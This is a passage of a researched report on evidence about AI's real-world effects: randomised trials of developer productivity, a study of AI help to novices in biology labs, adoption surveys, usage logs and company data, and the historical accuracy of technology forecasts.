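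A few missing tasks of this kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours each without AI and 3.8 hours with it, plus one that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial will measure a 5% saving. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 36.2, a saving of 35%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably too low, though it notes that selection did not affect most developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis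 of the data, puts the overall speed-up at 6%. It reaches 20% after adjusting for the kinds of tasks and developers that might be missing, using values deliberately chosen to favour AI.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading AI models outperform experts on several written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could teach amateurs dangerous laboratory skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

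The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

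Hong and colleagues therefore combined the data from all five tasks. This analysis suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results make a modest benefit likely, but the researchers chose the combined analysis only after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the main outcome would have been.

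The upper limit of 2.62 also applies only to the models in the trial. Participants began with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only in August. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, such as recommending the wrong materials, so the trial cannot rule out a much larger effect from the models of late 2026.

### Perceived and measured gains

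Hong and colleagues also asked participants how useful they thought AI was. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI became less convinced that it helped them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The developers in METR's study still had a high opinion of AI after using it for many hours. One possible reason is that some of them found work with AI less tiring, which may have made the time seem shorter.

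People may also report how much faster they work when researchers want to know how much more valuable their work is. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. For example, AI might let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a huge speedup, but the researcher would never have spent a week on the dashboard.

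Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

In that trial, perceived savings exceeded measured savings by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from later survey answers would not reliably correct them, because the gap may be quite different for other work or better tools. METR knows of no other study that measured both perceived and actual savings for the same people and the same outcome.

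### Trials that found gains

Most laboratory experiments with programmers have found that AI helps. Becker and colleagues cite experiments by Peng and others, which found a 56% speed-up, and by Paradis and others, which found 21%. Programmers in Peng's experiment had to write a very basic web server, the kind of standard exercise that appears many times in AI models' training data.

Results from ordinary work are more mixed. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that randomised trials in developers' normal jobs have found anything from no significant change to a significant rise in completed pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found a significant gain when they combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company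 gave a random selection of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across 4,867 developers, completed tasks rose by 26% (standard error 10.3 points, 95% interval roughly 6 to 46%).

METR measured hours per task, while Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks. To compare them, the table converts METR's results into output per hour.

| Trial | Date of tools | Change in output | 95% interval |
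|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–2024 | +26% | +6% to +46% |
| Becker and colleagues | Early 2025 | −16% | −28% to −2% |
| METR, returning developers | Late 2025 | +22% | −8% to +61% |
| METR, new developers | Late 2025 | +4% | −8% to +18% |

The clearest gain came from the oldest and weakest tools, so model quality cannot explain all the differences. Some of the differences probably come from how researchers measure output. Developers can complete more pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish, so a researcher who counted lines would have reported a large gain. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in the research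 on coding assistants, but a typical study uses only five.

### Why the same tool can help one person and slow down another

The people also differed. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era (2026)* notes that less experienced developers gained more in the company trials, while METR deliberately chose experts. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to do a task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is unusable. The expected time is

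time with AI = p + c + (1 − s)·T

Here p is the time spent writing prompts and waiting, c is the time spent checking, s is the chance that the result is usable, and T is the time the task takes by hand. AI saves time only if s is greater than (p + c)/T. In the table, prompting and checking together take 45 minutes.

| Chance of a usable result | Newcomer (120 minutes by hand) | Expert (60 minutes by hand) |
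|---|---|---|
| 45% | 111 minutes | 78 minutes |
| 75% | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 57 minutes | 51 minutes |

At 45% reliability, the tool saves the newcomer a little time but makes the expert 30% slower. At 90%, it helps both. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore turn a slowdown into a speed-up, which may partly explain the difference between METR's two trials. Strict standards have the opposite effect, because they make a result less likely to be usable. METR's developers worked on projects with demanding rules for documentation and tests, which AI agents often failed to meet even when the main part of their code worked.

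The model leaves out half-finished results that still save some work, and errors that nobody notices. But a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba found a similar pattern in customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers, about half of whom supervised an AI agent that answered certain standard enquiries. The agent finished 35% of its chats without help, in 65% less time than workers needed for similar chats. When a worker had to take over because the problem was too hard for the agent, the chat took 19% longer than usual. If the worker took over only after monitoring software had detected a frustrated customer, it took 41% longer. (These three comparisons use matched chats, because nobody can randomly assign which chats go wrong.)

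Overall, the standard enquiries took 16.8% less time (p < 0.001), but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings also fell for the chats that the agent finished alone, even though those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. They may have disliked the agent's manner rather than its answers. The paper appeared in May 2026, but the trial ran in August 2024, so its results do not describe current agents.

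### What trials miss

Fewer than 6% of the chats in the Alibaba trial were standard enquiries of this kind. Workers with an agent also handled their other chats 1.8% faster and received slightly better ratings for them, apparently because they had fewer distractions. Because these other chats made up 94% of the total, they account for more than half of the overall 3.2% reduction in chat time. Measuring only the chats the agent handled would have missed this gain.

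Most trials also give people a new tool while leaving the rest of the organisation as it was, much as early factory owners attached electric motors to the old shafts. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning instead studied 515 fast-growing start-ups and gave a random group of them information on how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, without wanting to hire more people.

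This is some of the best evidence that firms gain from learning where to use AI, and that many had not worked this out on their own. The average revenue gain may overstate what a typical firm gained, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. For example, if 90 of 100 firms stay at a revenue of 10 and the other ten rise from 10 to 100, average revenue also becomes 1.9 times as high, but the typical firm gains nothing. Start-ups can also reorganise much more easily than a bank or a hospital, so the result may not apply to organisations like those.

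Forecasters also can seldom tell from trials how fast the benefit is growing. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done (2026)* points out that randomised trials in real jobs compare having AI with not having it, rather than newer models with older ones. The results arrive late, too. Alibaba's took 21 months to appear, during which time horizons would double about five times if they double every four months.

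Better tools also make trials harder to run. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to one hour, researchers still have to pay someone in the comparison group for all ten hours, and fewer people will agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers cannot hold back, though fixed tasks would be less like their normal work. Researchers could also randomly assign people to this year's model or last year's. Fewer would refuse, because nobody would have to work without AI, and the trial would measure how much a year of model progress helps people in their work.

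## Surveys, usage logs and company data: how far AI is in use

Trials measure how AI affects people who have access to it. To forecast deployment, researchers also need to know how many people use AI and for how much of their work. Estimates vary widely, largely because researchers ask different questions.

In October 2025, 10% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In November the Bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share soon rose to about 18%. The new question also covers uses such as a shop owner writing advertisements with a chatbot. The share measured by the old question had grown by four percentage points over the previous year, so real growth can account for less than one point of the jump.

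### Surveys and company filings

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 19.8% on the new question in late April 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, the share would double in a little over two years.

These figures count a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 35.3% used AI in late March. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each, of which 18% use AI, and ten firms with 500 workers each, of which 35% do. Then about 20% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 34% of workers. Neither percentage shows how many workers use AI themselves.

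McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. This could mean that agents add little to earnings, or that many companies are still in the early, costly part of the productivity J-curve.

Yu and colleagues used company annual reports instead of questionnaires. Large American companies file these reports with the stock-market regulator, and the law forbids materially false statements in them. The researchers extracted every paragraph that mentions AI and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate each company from 1 (no sign of current use) to 5 (AI deeply embedded across the business). For 2025, 11% of companies scored a 5, and a further 10% scored a 4, which means they used AI in production and expected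 a financial result. The two groups together made up 5% of companies in 2022. In 2025, 62% of technology companies scored a 4 or 5, compared with roughly one in seven of the others.

Annual reports cover what matters to investors, so the score partly reflects whether a company sells AI. A chip maker can score a 5 because of its products, while a retailer whose staff use chatbots every day may leave that out of its report.

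For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues instead surveyed workers, in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which AI had helped with. They call current use "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but for most tasks, fewer than half of the workers who do them use it. In November 2026, economists gave Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve much the same description, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

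The same survey series supplied the August 2024 figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cited, which appear at the bottom of the table.

| Measure | Date | Value | What was asked or counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | October 2025 | 10% | Firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks |
| Census Bureau, new wording | April 2026 | 19.8% | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
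| Census Bureau, new wording | Summer 2026 | 22% | The same |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more employees | March 2026 | 35.3% | The same |
| McKinsey | 2026 | 40% | Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents |
| McKinsey | 2026 | 37% | Companies that report any effect on earnings |
| Yu and colleagues | 2025 | 11% | S&P 500 companies with AI deeply embedded in the business |
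| Workers' survey | August 2024 | 40% | Adults who used generative AI |
| Workers' survey | August 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | Share of work hours spent using it |

A forecaster could quote this table accurately to argue either that AI is everywhere or that it has hardly arrived. The figures for hours come closest to measuring deployed capability because they show how much work involves AI, but they are two years old, while some of the other figures are from this year.

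Bick and colleagues also tested whether AI's technical ability predicts its use. Economists have built "exposure scores" that rate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. These scores explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on which score is used. Clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their scores suggest, perhaps because many have modest technical skills or work under privacy and compliance rules. Workers with a lot of autonomy often use it more than predicted, because they don't need permission and may benefit more from getting more done.

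### What usage logs add

Survey respondents may forget or exaggerate how much they use AI, but a company that runs an AI service records every message. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy for their staff. The amount of text it produced, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, doubling about every three months. That is about as fast as METR's time horizons grew, and more than eight times as fast as the share of firms using AI in the Census survey.

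Organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025 increased their use nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth. New customers account for the rest. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI would miss the growth among existing customers.

However, tokens measure text rather than work. If twice as many people each send 1.75 times as many messages and get answers twice as long, the number of tokens also grows sevenfold. The longer answers may be more useful or merely longer. The data also leave out personal accounts and other companies' products, so a firm that switches to ChatGPT Enterprise looks like a new user of AI even if its staff have used a competitor's chatbot for years. (All the researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors.)

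Chatterji and colleagues analysed use by type of worker six months after adoption, drawing on 1,764 organisations and about 17 million messages. People in nearly every kind of job used the product, and early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff. Among American public companies, adopters were larger than non-adopters and spent more on research, so the growth figures come from firms that were probably better prepared than most.

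Logs are less reliable about what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with classifications of chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 in how much people use AI for each task. In the OpenAI data, more than 15% of chats count as "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task lists include it. A lawyer who polishes a contract is drafting a legal document, but software that sees only the text will probably classify it as editing. Researchers who use chat logs to identify which occupations AI is changing may therefore pick the wrong ones.

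### From more code to more software in use

Even perfect records of AI use would not show how much people produce with it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang on coding activity, software releases and downloads. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

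Much of the gain thus disappears between writing code and releasing it, possibly because of bottlenecks. Suppose coding makes up 36% of the work that goes into a release, and the rest (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing) takes as long as before. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast then produces about 30% more releases, and even infinitely fast coding would produce only 56% more. Like counts of pull requests, the activity figure could also rise without any real gain, for example if programmers write code that they later throw away. The typical loss may also be smaller, since 180% is the top of the range.

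The rest of the gain is lost between release and use, since a third more programs brought no extra downloads. People have limited time for new software, so the additional programs may just compete for the same users. A forecaster who expected software use to grow as fast as coding activity would have been far off. The extra software may still be valuable, because a better version of a program can help its existing users, and programs that people write for themselves never appear in a download count.

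Managers describe a similar loss within companies. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), the workplace consultant Brian Elliott says that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any results. He adds that AI has sped up writing code, but not working out what to do with it. Some banks are holding back because they fear being liable if an AI agent buys something a customer does not want.

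### AI inside OpenAI and Google

Slow adoption should matter least at an AI company, where staff know the tools well and have strong reasons to use them. According to OpenAI's November update on its research, its median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices in October 2026, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. In mid-August, OpenAI had put the median at just over $600. iXBT reports that agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day.

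OpenAI also estimated how often agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate doubled to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models.

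The average therefore depends on what researchers ask for. Suppose they give agents only two kinds of task, and the agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, although the agents have not improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of the increase. Conversely, if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

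OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. By that answer, six people with agents would be worth as much as ten without them, so each person would be about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate comes from a hypothetical choice rather than a measurement, but it agrees with METR's survey, which found that the value of technical work rose 1.4 to 2 times. It is also far below the roughly elevenfold growth in agents' working time.

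Some of OpenAI's other records are harder to bias. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and one team has stopped holding its regular help sessions. Agents have apparently taken over some of this support. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since the count began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what agents write, and researchers credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

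Google has published more examples than statistics. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* lists the company's claims about its newest model: thousands of employees use it, it found memory savings of more than 300 tebibytes in Google's data centres, and it is helping to translate programs with over 800,000 lines of code into another language. These are substantial tasks, but the list does not show how often the model fails.

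### Naam's case against benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses such company data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would suggest about nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters' charts predict.

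OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of Naam's figure. If tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours and those of four to eight hours as 5.7 (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), a curve like METR's gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October. This matches Naam's figure, although he also adjusted his for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The match is only limited support, because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes.

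The growth rate depends heavily on the success rate chosen. By the same calculation, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months.

The two rates differ because task length came to matter less for success. In March, agents did nearly twice as well on the shorter tasks as on the longer ones. By October the shorter tasks had only a modest advantage, so the fitted curve is flatter, and success rises more slowly to 80% as tasks get shorter. Agents may be unreliable even on short tasks, or some tasks may be impossible because the request was unclear or a tool was broken. The next table shows the 80% horizon after excluding a fixed share of tasks assumed to be impossible.

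| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

Even in the bottom row, the October horizon is far below nine hours, so Naam's claim about the size of the gap holds up well. His claim that real progress is much slower may be true, but it is less certain, because a modest number of impossible tasks would make fast progress look slow at this success rate. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether progress is slow or only looks slow.

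Part of the gap comes from how researchers measure a task's length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the task's field could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own experts, this difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam is right that the gaps are much larger than tenfold, but a remaining factor of three is less than two doublings, or about half a year of progress on METR's trend.

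People who expect rapid change can also object that work does not have to be autonomous to be useful. In OpenAI's earlier data, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent that then finishes a six-hour task, the task counts as a failure under OpenAI's measure of unaided success, even though the researcher has saved most of a day. The objection is strong for ordinary productivity but weaker for forecasts in which AI systems do research almost without people, because those forecasts depend on tasks that agents finish alone.

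As Naam acknowledges, METR and *AI 2027* had warned that results on real work could differ from benchmark results. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, published before his essay, listed the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI. The company data make it possible to measure that gap at one firm, but they do not yet show whether better models will close it.

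### Revenue and productivity

Revenue is a broader measure because it shows what customers will pay for AI, whatever they use it for. Sherwood News puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In late September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that it was near $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, had put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Annualised figures project a recent short period over a whole year, so neither company has earned that much in twelve months. If both reports are correct, their combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion. Revenue has grown very fast, but that total is still less than half a per cent of the size of the American economy, and many of the customers live elsewhere.

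Customers may pay for AI before they know what it is worth to them. Peck describes an executive who inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the company had gained. But revenue can also understate AI's value, because it excludes the value to people who use free chatbots and because competition can keep prices far below what customers would pay.

Peck reports that national productivity statistics do not yet clearly show that AI has raised output per hour of work. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes further, claiming that AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. He points out that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat for S&P 500 companies other than the seven technology giants. Yu and colleagues found no link between AI adoption and revenue per employee either, although companies that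 had adopted AI deeply had higher profit margins.

Revenue per worker can stay flat even when workers produce more. If AI lets every firm in an industry produce 20% more per worker, and competition then cuts prices by a sixth, revenue per worker does not change, because customers receive the whole gain as lower prices. Slok's figures are good evidence that most companies have not grown richer from AI, but weaker evidence that AI has not made anyone more productive.

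National statistics adjust for prices, but they are too noisy to show a small gain. If people use AI for 6% of their working hours and get 25% more done in those hours, output per hour rises by 1.5%. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, while productivity growth often changes by more than a full point from one year to the next. The statistics are evidence against a very large effect, however. If AI had already made a quarter of all work twice as productive, output per hour would be up by 25%, and the rise would be obvious in the data.

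### Why low use is hard to interpret

People may appear to use AI for little of their work because it can't do more, because they have been slow to adopt it, or because researchers don't see all of the use. In the table, each firm appears to use AI for 10% of its tasks.

| Firm | Tasks AI can do | Share of those for which staff use it | Share of use that researchers record | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
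| Weak tool | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Slow adoption | 50% | 20% | 100% | 10% |
| Poor measurement | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

If everyone used AI wherever it works, use would rise to 20% at the firm with the weak tool and to 50% at the other two. A better model would help the first firm most, while the second needs training or new rules. A forecaster who sees only the 10% figure can't tell which of these changes would help.

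Bick and colleagues found that for most tasks, some workers use AI while others with the same task do not. AI evidently helps some of these workers, so a complete inability to do the task can't explain why others don't use it. Limits on AI's ability could still explain part of the difference, since the same task title covers easy and hard cases, and one employer may accept a rough draft that another would reject.

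At OpenAI, where slow adoption can hardly be the main problem, agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Most of those failures must come from limited ability, missing information or errors in the records. But AI companies are unusual workplaces, and a bank may have all the same technical problems and also be slowed by legal review. To separate the causes at other firms, researchers would need those firms to record, for a fixed set of tasks, whether staff tried AI, whether they could use the result, and what they did with any time they saved.

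## The track record of technology forecasts

If past forecasters usually erred in one direction, people could correct new forecasts for that bias. The evidence so far suggests that forecasters who extend measured trends might be more accurate than those who rely on judgement, and that forecasters might underestimate what a technology can do but overestimate how quickly people will start using it.

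In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave more accurate forecasts than expert judgement. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Part of the quantitative methods' advantage may come from the choice of subject, because a forecaster can only extend a trend where somebody has kept records. Fye and colleagues found no general bias towards optimism, since forecasters expected events too late about as often as too early.

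### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) evaluated these forecasts in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* Eight experts from industry and universities independently graded each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that came true and 3 for "not yet". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower.

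About 45% of the forecasts passed. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) lists the best and worst. The panel gave its top grades to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and its lowest to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The pass mark was fairly strict. A forecast graded 2 by five judges and 3 by three would average 2.4 and fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

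Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than this. They wrote that they would probably agree that 90 to 95% of these innovations were very likely. If "very likely" meant only a 65% chance, they should still have expected about 59 successes (90 × 0.65). Muehlhauser thinks they meant a higher chance, because they gave chances of up to 83% to another 25 innovations they listed as "less likely". By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a hard general knowledge question are right 70 to 80% of the time.

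When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He attributes the difference to a loop in which falling costs let more people experiment with a technology and find new applications, which sustain further improvement.

A strong trend without such a loop was not enough for a reliable forecast. Airliner speeds roughly tripled between the mid-1930s and 1960 but have hardly increased since. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that anyone who had projected the progress of 1966 forward would have expected far more than happened in transport, materials and drugs, and too little only in electronics. Albright's loop is a plausible way to distinguish fields where following the trend helps from those where it misleads, but he identified it after the results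 were known.

Some of the failed forecasts were also wrong about what would be possible, and others about what people would want. Nobody found out how to make humans hibernate. The United States dug test craters with nuclear explosives in the 1960s, but nobody wanted canals and mines made that way. Kay gives automated grocery stores as another example of something feasible that people did not want.

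### Two gradings of Kurzweil's predictions

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009. In 2010 he graded 147 of these predictions and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the book's account of 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. They judged a little over 40% true or weakly true, and a slightly larger share false or weakly false.

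Kurzweil used "essentially correct" for predictions that came true a year or two late. Only 12 predictions got this label, so it explains little of the difference in grades. More of the difference probably comes from how literally each side read the text. For example, Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer. By then, dictation software was on sale and worked reasonably well, but most people still typed. A grader who checks whether the technology existed will be far more generous than one who reads "most" literally. Many of the predictions were that something would be common, so a product being on sale is weak evidence that they came true.

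Independent grading does not fully solve this problem. Albright's eight judges also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and they agreed least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. It is also unclear what score would be good. Being right 40% of the time might be good for bold predictions made ten years ahead, but nobody had asked other experts in 1999 how likely the same events were. Muehlhauser notes that a similar comparison is missing for Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

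### Official forecasts of solar and nuclear power

Solar power is the best-known case of official forecasts underestimating how widely a technology would be used. At the end of 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, expected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that in 2016.

The table compares the IEA's figure with a simple trend forecast. In the first row, capacity is assumed to grow by the same percentage each year, from 23 to 244 GW. In the second, it keeps growing at the previous decade's rate of about 40% a year.

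| Solar capacity | End of 2016 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| On the IEA's path | 50 GW | 124 GW |
| On the earlier trend | 242 GW | 3,580 GW |
| Actual | about 300 GW | about 1,900 GW |

The trend forecast, which ignores all limits to growth, is slightly too low after seven years and nearly double the actual figure after 15, because growth slowed. The IEA's path is much further off, too low by a factor of 15.

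The IEA also underestimated solar growth for years. Nat Bullard, an energy analyst, found that over most of the 2010s actual installations typically beat its five-year forecasts by 235%. Its main scenarios assumed roughly the policies governments had already adopted, and edition after edition showed yearly installations flattening near their current level. Subsidies in Germany and elsewhere created a large market, Chinese manufacturers built factories to supply it, and module prices fell by about 90% in ten years. Cheaper panels then sold with less subsidy. The IEA has always said its scenarios are not forecasts, but governments and investors often used them that way.

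Solar power also had few of the obstacles that slow other technologies. Households use solar electricity the same way they use any other electricity, so nobody has to retrain or reorganise. By contrast, the driverless taxis that companies promised for around 2020 still had to become safe enough to use.

Official forecasts of deployment have also been far too high. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the world ended up with about 350. Mobile phones did far better than expected. In the early 1980s, consultants reportedly told the American phone company AT&T that the market would reach about 900,000 phones by 2000. By then there were more than 100 million in the United States alone. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, accepts the common impression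 that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but gives mobile phones and computers as exceptions.

### What experts expected of AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the most systematic forecasts about AI. In 2022 it asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, a set of questions including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

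One such surprise proves little, because even events that a perfect forecaster gives an 8.6% chance sometimes happen. But the institute's later panel made the same kind of error repeatedly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026. The table uses his figures. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competition programming.

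| Measure | What most forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | below 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

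Forecasts of AI use were also too low, but by much less than forecasts of mathematics and programming scores. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. On this evidence, the errors shrank with each step from test scores to use to the wider economy.

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points. Suppose a model solves 2% of a test's problems and its odds of success double every three months. After the first three months it scores about 4%. Someone who expects another two points every three months will predict about 18% after two years, but the model will score 84%.

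Mathematics surprised people most. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a comparable achievement was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven problems in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate it.

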